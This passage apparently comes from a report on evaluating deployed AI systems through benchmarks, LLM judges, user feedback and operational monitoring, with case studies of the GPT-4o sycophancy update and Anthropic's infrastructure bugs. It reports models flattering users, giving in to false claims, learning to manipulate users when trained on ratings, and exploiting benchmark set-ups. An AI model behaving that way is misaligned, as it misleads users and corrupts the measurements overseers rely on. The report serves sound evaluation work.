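Shah and colleagues attribute the rise in the other column partly to improvement in the model-written rubrics. This can't be right as stated, because o3 wrote its 823 rubrics once and only the notes changed after that. One possible explanation is that the later versions produced mostly excellent notes and a few obvious failures, which would score lowest under any rubric. The spread of scores fits this explanation, since three quarters of the later notes scored at least 80%, yet the standard deviation was still about 28 points. That is roughly what would result if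 one note in ten scored zero and the rest scored about 95%. Those failures deserve more attention than the median score, which barely reflects them.

A tau of 0.42 to 0.46 is weak support for replacing clinicians' rubrics, but it does support using cheap rubrics to cover more cases as long as clinicians keep writing some of their own, as Shah and colleagues recommend.

Once most outputs score near 100%, a benchmark can still reveal that something has broken, but it has little room to show improvement. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of Qodo, a code-review software company that was at first unimpressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests were short coding tasks, while the model's gains were on longer, more complex ones, so the company had to build harder tests to see the improvement.

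### How far to trust the judge

Shah and colleagues attribute score differences between versions to real differences in the notes because repeated scores were so similar. That conclusion requires consistent scores, but consistency is not enough, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

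LLM judges do much better when a criterion is concrete. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents respond to a computer break-in, awards marks at specific checkpoints. A security expert graded ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the LLM judges' scores. The correlation between the expert's scores and the judges' was 0.96, and they differed by at most one point for 98% of the checkpoints.

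LLM judges agree less with people when the scoring criteria are vaguer. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLM judges and three people scored the same answers under three rubrics. On the most checkable rubric, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the level of agreement among the people themselves. On the two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66%. Agreement among people is the right comparison because, as *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) points out, nobody can reasonably expect a judge to agree with human raters more than they agree with each other.

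Some criteria in Hyperscribe's rubrics are easy to check, such as whether a note records an illness as the father's. Others, such as whether a treatment plan is adequate, are matters of opinion, and the judge was probably less reliable on those. The best-and-worst rule would not reveal this, because it tests the rubric and the judge only on two very different notes. Comparing the judge's marks with clinicians' marks on each criterion, for a sample of ordinary notes, would be more informative.

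Judges also have known biases, and may favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or their own text. Position should not affect Hyperscribe's scores if the judge sees one note at a time, but a version could score higher just by writing longer notes. Adding a second judge from another company is of limited help because both may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different providers.

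The same paper warns that a judge can rank outputs in the same order as people would but give them all lower scores than people would. This does little harm when a team compares two versions, but it matters if the team requires a fixed score, such as 90%.

Ordinary scoring code can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of AI agents. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a scoring rule that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the test repaired and less restrictive software around the model, it scored 95%. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits have found frequent flaws in widely used agent benchmarks, including incomplete checking code and set-ups that an agent can exploit. The practical remedy is to have someone read a sample of the outputs next to their scores.

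### What the cases leave out

Even a perfect judge can score only the cases in the benchmark. Hyperscribe's set covers 35 specialty categories, but only 4.4% of the cases, or about 36, involve severe illness (high acuity). A new version could fail all 36 with little change in the overall median. The 736 real cases also come from only 168 patients, an average of more than four each, so they are less varied than 736 cases from separate patients would be.

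Each case also covers only a segment of a consultation. The median transcript is 419 words long, perhaps three minutes of talk. If Hyperscribe starts to lose or duplicate entries after forty minutes, most of these cases will end before the fault appears.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that stored transcripts cannot reveal faults like those in the pause and stop buttons. The transcripts also don't show whether a note arrived too late to be useful, or whether a mistake appears in a part of the screen where doctors tend to overlook it.

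Teams can fill some gaps with synthetic cases invented by people or models. Hyperscribe's benchmark includes 87, mostly to cover situations that were rare in the real material, such as serious mental illness. In a blind test, clinicians correctly identified synthetic cases in 95 of 110 judgements (86.4%). The giveaways included polished language, speakers who never interrupted each other, and drugs that don't exist.

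The clinicians were worse at telling synthetic cases from real ones than the 86.4% implies, because they often labelled real cases synthetic. They recognised real cases only 63.5% of the time, and only 95 of their 313 "synthetic" answers were correct. The differences they noticed still matter, because they may make synthetic cases easier for the system. Clinicians took interruptions and doctors' personal anecdotes as signs of a real conversation, and several reported that Hyperscribe often mistook a doctor's anecdote for the patient's history. A synthetic conversation without anecdotes cannot trigger that error.

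GitHub had a similar problem when it tested a system that looks for passwords and other secrets in code. The model sometimes assessed the wrong piece of text because another piece nearby looked more like a secret. Tests with only one suspicious item per example would have missed this. GitHub therefore supplements realistic cases with invented ones, some of which are based on failures it has seen.

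Shah and colleagues argue that synthetic cases don't have to pass as real as long as they help the team improve the system. That is reasonable, and they could have tested it by reporting the seven versions' scores separately for real and synthetic cases. If the versions ranked in the same order on both, the unnatural dialogue probably does little harm.

### Tuning to the test

A fixed set of cases loses some of its value each time a team uses it. Suppose engineers try twenty prompts and keep the one with the highest score. That prompt may be better, but its score is probably also partly due to luck with these particular cases, which will not carry over to new patients. If the engineers then add an instruction for each failure, the score will rise further, but live performance may hardly change because the prompt is overfitted to these cases.

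Hyperscribe's results show little sign of it, since three rounds of engineering failed to raise the median and the gain came with newer models. The problem could still apply in a subtler way. The clinicians wrote their criteria after looking at notes from the versions then available, so the rubrics probably focus on those versions' mistakes. A newer model may avoid all of them and make different ones that no criterion covers, so a note that scores 95% isn't necessarily 95% correct.

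Publishing the cases creates another risk, because AI companies may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and the models may then do well by remembering the answers. But private methods and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on, as Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*. A fair compromise is to publish the method and most of the cases, and keep the rest private.

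### Keeping a benchmark useful

Failures in live use are the best source of new test cases. An Anthropic course on testing recommends that the team responsible for an incident write a test for it and keep that test in the suite permanently. Microsoft's *Convert agent traces into evaluation datasets (preview)* explains how to draw cases from traces, the stored records of live conversations. For a known incident, staff can select traces from a narrow period around it. They should also select traces from only one version of the system, since several versions would mix old behaviour with new.

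Someone then has to decide what the right answer was, because the outcome in the log may be misleading. At GitHub, a developer might close a warning about an exposed password because the warning was false, because they had changed the password, or because they had decided to accept the risk. Once a reviewer has decided, the criterion can be very specific. In Microsoft's example, a reply about a refund left out the 30-day deadline, and a reviewer's comment can be turned into a check for that one case.

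Adding a second case in which the obvious fix would be wrong helps. Alongside the patient whose father had bipolar disorder, the team could include a patient who has the illness herself. Otherwise, a prompt that attributed every psychiatric illness to a relative would pass. Anthropic did the same for web search in its Claude chatbot, testing both questions that called for a search and questions the model should answer from memory.

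The next step is to remove private data. Shah and colleagues combined automatic pattern matching with manual review, which is important because people put private details in unexpected places. In a worked example from the Anthropic course, an insurer's software keeps fields marked as private out of its logs, but a customer's name and phone number still get through because someone typed them into a free-text field. Reviewers also need to keep replacements consistent. If they change a patient's age in the transcript but not in the chart, the case will test how the system handles a contradiction that wasn't in the original records.

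Some cases should go into a hidden set that engineers don't use while making changes. Microsoft describes this arrangement in a November 2026 post about its Foundry platform. An automatic optimiser uses two sets of cases to search for better instructions and models, and a third set, which it never uses, helps decide whether the result can go live. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that the optimiser is still in preview, but the separation is just as useful when people write the prompts. All the cases from one patient should go into the same set, or the hidden cases will be too similar to the visible ones. Once engineers have studied a hidden failure to fix it, that case is no longer hidden and needs a replacement.

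Old cases go stale in two ways. Sometimes the right answer changes, as when the furniture shop shortened its return period, and the team must correct the case or delete it. Other times the answer is still right but every version now passes. Anthropic suggests moving such cases to a regression suite, where nearly everything should pass and any failure is a warning. New, harder cases can then replace them in the set that measures improvement. This takes regular work, so somebody needs to be responsible for it. Anthropic found that a dedicated team worked best for the testing software, with product teams and subject experts contributing most of the cases.

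Finally, whenever the benchmark changes, the team should rerun the live assistant on the new version, so that it and the next candidate are scored on the same cases. The furniture shop's live assistant passed 382 of 420 cases, or 91%. Suppose staff add 30 cases about purchases made before the policy change, and the next candidate passes 398 of the 450, or 88%. When they rerun the live assistant on the enlarged set, it passes 386, or 86%. The candidate is therefore better, although it would have looked worse if staff had compared its 88% with the earlier 91%.

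A change to the judge calls for the same precaution, because a new scoring prompt can change the scores even when the system hasn't changed. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of a judge's scores depends on its prompt, model and settings, so the team should record all three with every result. It should also save outputs from the old version of the system. If the new judge scores those outputs differently, the judge caused the difference. If their scores stay the same but fresh outputs from the old version score lower, the cause may be an unannounced update to the hosted model.

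## What does user feedback reveal, and when does it mislead?

User feedback can reveal some of what a benchmark misses, such as questions nobody expected and faults like those in Hyperscribe's pause button. But unlike a benchmark, which scores every case it contains, feedback covers only what users choose to report. Most users report nothing, and the rest can describe only what they have noticed.

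### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is anything users deliberately tell the organisation about the system, such as a thumbs-up, a complaint to customer service or the 107 comments on Hyperscribe. Implicit feedback is what staff infer from ordinary use, for example when somebody edits a draft, repeats a request or leaves halfway through a task. It is more plentiful but ambiguous.

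| What the user does | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request | The system misunderstood | The user had left something out |
| Edits the draft | The draft was wrong | The user prefers a different style |
| Leaves after one answer | The answer was useless | The answer was all the user needed |
| Accepts the draft unchanged | The draft was right | The user did not read it |

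Some users' dissatisfaction leaves no trace in the logs. Someone who copies a poor draft into another program and fixes it there, for example, looks the same as a satisfied user. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Most of the 11 experienced users said they often just repeated or reworded the request. Others started a new conversation, tried a rival product or corrected the output themselves.

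### Who responds?

Few people use rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In nine weeks, they sent about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 replies, or 0.6%. These ratings appeared in 2% of their conversations.

The researchers then used a language model to classify the tone of the developers' follow-up messages. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, so this method detected a reaction 13 times as often as the buttons did. It was also less certain than the buttons, because the model's label matched that of human readers 75% of the time. The model often mislabeled pasted error messages as anger until the team added a step to ignore them.

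Published rates of user feedback depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which just under 4% contained feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. They counted as feedback any rewording of the request and any question about something the reply had left out, and they looked only at conversations that had continued past the first reply.

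People give feedback much more often when someone asks them to. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which participants agreed to report on each analysis they completed, and they sent 96 reports for 111 conversations. An organisation could invite a small random sample of its users to report on everything they do for a week. It would learn more about the majority who don't usually give feedback than it would from many more voluntary ratings.

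People who volunteer feedback are unlikely to be typical users. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, aiming for people who had sent feedback. More than three quarters were under 35 and 63% were men, but the researchers recruited partly through programmers' forums, so the sample was bound to lean young and male. Still, inexperienced users do seem to be missing because they don't know that they can give a chatbot feedback. Four of the five whom Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed had not known this.

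Unhappy users may also drop out, as some practices may have done after a trial of Hyperscribe. Google's developers were slightly less likely to return the following month if their messages had been negative (a weak correlation of 0.15).

### Errors that users do not notice

A clinician can report a false statement in a note only after spotting it. The review *For the record* explains that omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the reader has to recognise what is missing.

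Users can miss even an obvious fabrication in a model's output. In the study *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited drafts written by a language model. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted the passage, but the least experienced left it in. Developers would not have learned of the error from that physician's rating.

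The best large-scale evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automatic classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. The classifier checked for signs that a user had come to believe something false during the conversation, or had acted against their own values, typically by sending a personal message that Claude had drafted.

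Conversations with signs of a new false belief received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation, while those in which users had acted against their values received a much lower share. Many people in the second group said they regretted what they had sent, whereas people who have just adopted a false belief think they have learned something, which would explain the difference. Ratings of the first kind are misleading because they make harmful conversations look better than average, though both kinds were very rare and the classifier made mistakes.

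The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the number of faults. It is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{reports} = \text{conversations} \times \text{share faulty} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant handles 28,000 conversations a week and gives a wrong answer in 5% of them, or 1,400. Customers notice half of these errors, and 4% of those who notice complain, which makes 28 complaints. A new version gives wrong answers in 7% of conversations, or 1,960, but writes so fluently that customers notice only a quarter of the errors. Complaints fall to about 20, although errors have risen by 40%.

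### Why pleasing answers earn good ratings

Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. People generally like it. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality than another model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more.

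Users who prefer a sycophantic assistant may not believe that it gives better advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. More than half (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those people tended to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A single thumbs-up button doesn't record which of these reasons a user had.

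Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both accuracy and user approval for one model under four sets of instructions. They first tested how often each version was right when a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or improve an email. The accuracy-first version got lower ratings for satisfaction and respectfulness than the other three.

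But they did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one, which suggests that people penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Satisfaction scores therefore would not have revealed the problem with the most sycophantic version, which gave in to nearly every false claim. However, the participants were discussing opinions and emails, so they had little chance to see those factual errors.

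Speed and length may affect ratings too. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), users of a health-coaching assistant rated replies that arrived within 10 seconds 4.25 out of 5 on average, and those that took more than 30 seconds 3.98. Highly rated messages averaged 2,123 characters and poorly rated ones 1,275. Both correlations were weak, and the slower replies may have answered harder questions.

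Users sometimes praise a model for a reply it should not have given. When Liu and colleagues looked into why the requests behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than average, they found users thanking the model for going along with requests it should have refused.

### Is feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues also tried to use complaints to improve a model. They had a stronger model read each complaint and rewrite the reply that caused it, then trained on the rewritten replies. This helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests. They concluded that feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as training data.

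Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scoring instead. They asked two models to revise 1,000 replies that had drawn real complaints, once with the complaint and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%.

An LLM judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose the working revision in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. A team that relied on such a judge could easily conclude that user feedback hadn't helped.

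This argument has a weakness, because another language model decided whether each problem was fixed, and on the real complaints its verdicts agreed only slightly with a person's. The researchers therefore ran the same experiment on replies they had deliberately damaged, where the verdicts were much more reliable. Complaints still helped both models, and the judge still failed to prefer the working revision in 45% of the larger model's cases. Here too, a judge would probably do better if asked a concrete question, such as whether the fault is gone.

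Only some complaints call for a change to the system. In the same study, a model classified just 47.9% of the real complaints as ones that should affect the answer for everyone who asks the same question. The others were personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. That preference belongs in the user's settings, whereas a missing cooking time is a fault in the recipe. Sorting complaints this way before acting on them would remove much of the noise.

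### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

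| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and staff start two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the behaviour is unacceptable and change the model's standing instructions late at night to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
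| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the longer account |

The update had been through several kinds of review. Benchmark results for mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". A small share of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it.

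None of these steps measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, but nobody had turned that rule into a test that a new version had to pass.

User feedback had three roles in the episode, the first as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

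*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models that learned to manipulate users after repeated training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The paper identifies imperfect feedback as the root cause and predicts that other training methods would have the same problem.

OpenAI then used feedback as a measure in the A/B test, where it looks at thumbs ratings, users' choices between two responses and patterns of use. These results favoured release. After the launch, feedback was one of the signals that showed staff within two days what was wrong.

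The first two uses failed because the new reward and the A/B test both depended on whether people liked a response at the time. If training pushes a model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-ups will probably favour the new model, whether its replies are better or merely more flattering. The A/B test was therefore not an independent check on the training. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

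It is less clear why feedback worked after the launch, because OpenAI does not say which messages or figures persuaded its staff. It was probably partly because many more people were using the model, and for longer. A single compliment seems polite, but a user who gets one for every idea, including the bad ones, will start to notice a pattern. Users can also describe that pattern in a written complaint, but not with a thumbs-down.

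Staff also use individual complaints differently from average results. In an A/B test, 100 pleased users outweigh five uneasy ones. When the same five people write to say that the model praises everything, staff can read their conversations, reproduce the behaviour and compare it with the Model Spec. The other 100 users may still be pleased, but their approval is no longer enough to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

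### The testers' unease

Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update when the benchmarks and the A/B test looked good. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

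OpenAI's decision to launch was easier to defend at the time than it is now. The testers had not identified the fault, and a company that stopped every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers.

Suitable tests are not hard to design. In one published test, which Naveed and Fain also used, a model assesses the same piece of work several times, while the user claims to like it, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. A model that gives higher marks when the user claims to have written the work is flattering the user. A test like this could have replaced a vague feeling with a number that managers could compare with the A/B result.

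OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or qualitative concerns, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and might let volunteers try some updates and comment on them before launch. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI does not explain in this account who can block a release or how serious a concern has to be.

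### What is wrong with current feedback forms?

The design of a feedback form affects what an organisation learns from it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a joint project between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay, which funded the work.

The researchers first inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight gave users no way to comment on those features, and the team recorded how the other 32 collected feedback. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and privacy specialists, each assessed three of 12 feedback tools against 11 criteria, such as how easy the tool was to find. Finally, the academic researchers watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. The product screenshots date from March 2025, so some of the designs may have changed since.

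Many of the faults would make a product awkward to use, such as buttons hidden in menus or puzzling labels like "Being lazy". Others would distort the evidence. Some products accepted praise and complaints on their websites but only complaints on phones, so phone users would look less satisfied even if they held the same opinions as website users. Some forms offered no category for harmful or biased output. Users also disagreed about whether a thumbs-down referred to one answer or to the whole feature.

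When Frik and colleagues asked participants to imagine a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some passed over the thumbs buttons, which they saw as a way to vote, and looked for another way to report it. A team that watches only its thumbs ratings may therefore miss the worst incidents, which users might report to customer service instead. The researchers recommend offering a separate "Report a problem" option alongside the thumbs.

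Their prototype asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then opened a form. After a thumbs-down, users could choose from eight common problems and write a comment. All of this was optional, and users had six seconds to withdraw their feedback after sending it. The privacy notice said a record of the session would be sent with the feedback. Participants liked both the list and the comment box, because the list would help the company send each report to the right team and the comment could explain what had happened. But many did not realise they could choose more than one problem.

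The prototype was a clickable mock-up, and participants acted out problems the researchers had given them. The study is therefore good evidence about which parts of a form confuse people, but not about whether the new form would attract more or better reports. eBay plans to use a version of the form, which could provide that evidence.

### What does a useful report contain?

A thumbs-down on its own shows only that a user was unhappy. To find the fault, an engineer needs the request, the reply, the earlier conversation and any documents the system retrieved. The feedback record should also include the time and the versions of the model, prompt and settings, because during a staged release a complaint without a version number could be about either the old system or the new one. The user's explanation matters too, since a log cannot show what they expected to happen.

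Users will not supply most of this themselves. Many of the eBay participants said they probably wouldn't bother to attach a screenshot, and some assumed the company already had a record of the session. Several people interviewed by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues found it hard even to explain what was wrong with a reply. The software should therefore attach the technical details automatically and leave the user to explain the problem.

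Privacy limits how much data a company can attach to user feedback. A conversation may include medical details, a home address or facts about someone who never agreed to use the system. Many participants in the eBay study expected the company to receive the conversation that led to the complaint, but only two of the 13 mentioned other data, such as their location or purchase history. In some products, the privacy notice appears only after the user has clicked a thumbs button, when the vote may already have been sent. Frik and colleagues recommend a short notice next to the "Submit" button, with a link to a page explaining who can see the feedback and how the company uses it.

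Participants also saw a switch for leaving out their user ID. Most were not very concerned about being identified, and some wanted the company to be able to contact them. Anonymity also prevents analysts from telling whether ten complaints came from ten users or from one. A random code for each user would solve that problem without revealing a name.

Privacy rules can also determine which questions researchers can answer. In the genetic-analysis trial, the researchers did not read participants' conversations, so when a conversation had no report, they could not tell whether it fell outside the study or someone had forgotten to send one. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time but keeps rated ones longer, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study changes over a year. They warn that the mix of people who give ratings may have shifted during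 that time. An organisation can reduce this problem by deleting the text of conversations on schedule but keeping a few harmless details about all of them, rated or not, such as the date, system version and general subject.

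## What does operational monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

Operational monitoring can record data about every request, including those that users don't comment on, so it may reveal faults that no user notices. But most of this data describes how the system ran, and a system can run smoothly while giving wrong answers.

### Four layers of monitoring

The layers differ in how quickly they give a signal and in whether anyone has to know the right answer.

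| Layer | Example at the furniture shop | Usual time to a signal | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Replies take nine seconds instead of five | Seconds to minutes | No |
| Format and rule checks | A reply offers a refund above the limit | Immediate, for each reply | No, only written rules |
| Shifts in inputs and outputs | Questions about garden benches double | Hours to weeks | No |
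| Quality scores from an LLM judge | Fewer sampled replies agree with the help articles | Minutes to days | Not for every reply, but people must check the judge |

Service-health monitoring records when each request arrives, when the reply leaves, and any failures or retries in between. It can trigger an alarm within minutes if 95th-percentile latency exceeds a limit. None of this requires reading the replies, so a fast, confident but false answer registers as healthy.

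Format and rule checks test each reply against conditions a program can verify, such as whether a date field contains a date. They can run before the user sees the reply, so the system can block it or ask the model to try again. They only cover rules somebody has thought of, so the Hyperscribe note that recorded a patient's father's psychiatric history as her own could have passed.

Analysts find shifts in traffic by comparing recent conversations with those from an earlier period. They might count topics, languages, refusals or requests to speak to a human. A small service may need weeks to collect enough conversations to compare. A shift is only a reason to look closer, since it may be seasonal. Questions about garden benches, for example, probably rise every spring.

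Quality scoring comes closest to measuring whether live answers are right. An LLM judge scores a sample of them against a rubric, perhaps with the current help article beside each reply. The scores are only as reliable as the judge, and a sample can easily miss rare faults. Suppose the shop scores 200 of its 4,000 daily conversations, and a serious fault affects one conversation in 1,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one example is about 18% for a day and about 75% for a week.

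### Completed notes and correct notes

Hyperscribe took a median of 8.1 seconds to process each audio segment. Shah and colleagues also timed the stages separately. Transcription took a median of 1.1 seconds, telling the speakers apart took 1.6, and finding the instructions took 5.9, so the team knows which stage to speed up. The team keeps reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, out of the live system because they are too slow and their delays are too unpredictable. If those models get faster, the team can use the same measurements to tell when they become usable.

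Errors affected 6.6% of attempts to generate a note. Two kinds dominated: the language model returned its output in an unexpected format, or a field contained the wrong type of value. The software then retried, and this recovered 94.2% of the errors. The share of notes that remained incomplete was therefore

$$6.6\% \times (100\% - 94.2\%) \approx 0.4\%$$

or about 220 of the roughly 57,600 notes. The team counted these errors during its benchmark experiments, so the rates in live consultations may be different.

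The other 99.6% were complete, but many were not good. In version 3, a quarter of the notes scored 50% or less on the benchmark. The 220 incomplete notes cannot explain these low scores, because even if all of them had come from version 3, they would have made up less than 3% of its notes.

The completion rate can also hide a growing fault. If the share of attempts with an error doubled to 13.2% and retries still recovered 94.2% of them, completion would fall only from 99.6% to 99.2%. Few people would notice that drop on a chart, although something would clearly have gone wrong with the model or the prompt. Teams should track errors both before and after retries. Each retry also takes time and uses tokens, so latency and cost may reveal the fault before the completion rate does.

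### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported that answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (17 September 2025) attributed the problem to three overlapping infrastructure bugs and denied that the company ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

| Bug | What went wrong | Models affected |
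|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for a coming feature, a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens | Sonnet 4, from 5 August |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips made very unlikely tokens look likely | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | A fast method for finding the likeliest next tokens sometimes lost the likeliest one | Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, from 25 or 26 August |

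The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent far more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

These percentages understate what some users experienced. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have later messages sent there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted. But on Amazon's cloud service the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Two customers could therefore have disagreed in good faith about whether anything was wrong.

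The corrupted output was easier to recognise. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. A format check can catch this kind of fault, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The compiler bug was the hardest to find. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a problem in which the model occasionally dropped the likeliest token. In August 2025, they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. Without it, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the fast, approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also rolled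 back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

The company's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a task can still end in a pass. The evaluations were also not sensitive enough.

A benchmark can easily miss a routing bug. Suppose 1,000 benchmark cases go through the same routing as customers' requests, and a quarter of the misrouted cases fail as a result. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, the bug causes two failures, which is well within the normal variation between runs. At 16%, it causes 40 failures and lowers the score by four percentage points, which the team would probably notice. If the benchmark runs on a separate copy of the system, the bug causes no benchmark failures at either rate.

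If the team recorded which server handled each benchmark request, it could compare scores between servers. A fault that barely changes the overall average would then be clear in the scores of the servers causing it.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's internal controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported as feedback. These limits protect users, but they also kept engineers from searching the failed conversations for examples that would reproduce the bugs. The reports engineers received described different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes in its infrastructure. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Plotting every change by date on the same chart as complaints and quality scores would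 have made the connection easier to see.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, shows that the company had identified the causes and deployed a mitigation for each by 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing error began. In its postmortem, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, tools for investigating users' reports while preserving privacy, and continuous quality tests on the production systems that customers use. The continuous tests are the most useful of the three because they can detect routing faults, and the company can write the prompts itself, so nobody needs to read a customer's conversation.

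Better tests solved only part of the problem. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic described another decline, this time in Claude Code. It followed several product changes, each of which affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule. The company began investigating reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the faults.

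### Data can change without performance falling

In the 2025 incident, quality fell although customers had not changed what they asked. Customers can also change what they ask without quality falling, so a team has to check for the two kinds of change separately. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose doing this with two kinds of hypothesis test. In a hypothesis test, the team assumes that nothing important has changed, then checks whether the observed difference is too large to be explained by chance.

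The test for data change compares the distribution of cases before deployment, $p_0$, with the distribution afterwards, $p_1$. The test for performance loss compares a score such as accuracy, $M_0$ before and $M_1$ after, and allows for a tolerable drop, $\tau$. The starting assumptions are

$$\text{data: } p_0 = p_1 \qquad\qquad \text{performance: } M_0 - M_1 \le \tau$$

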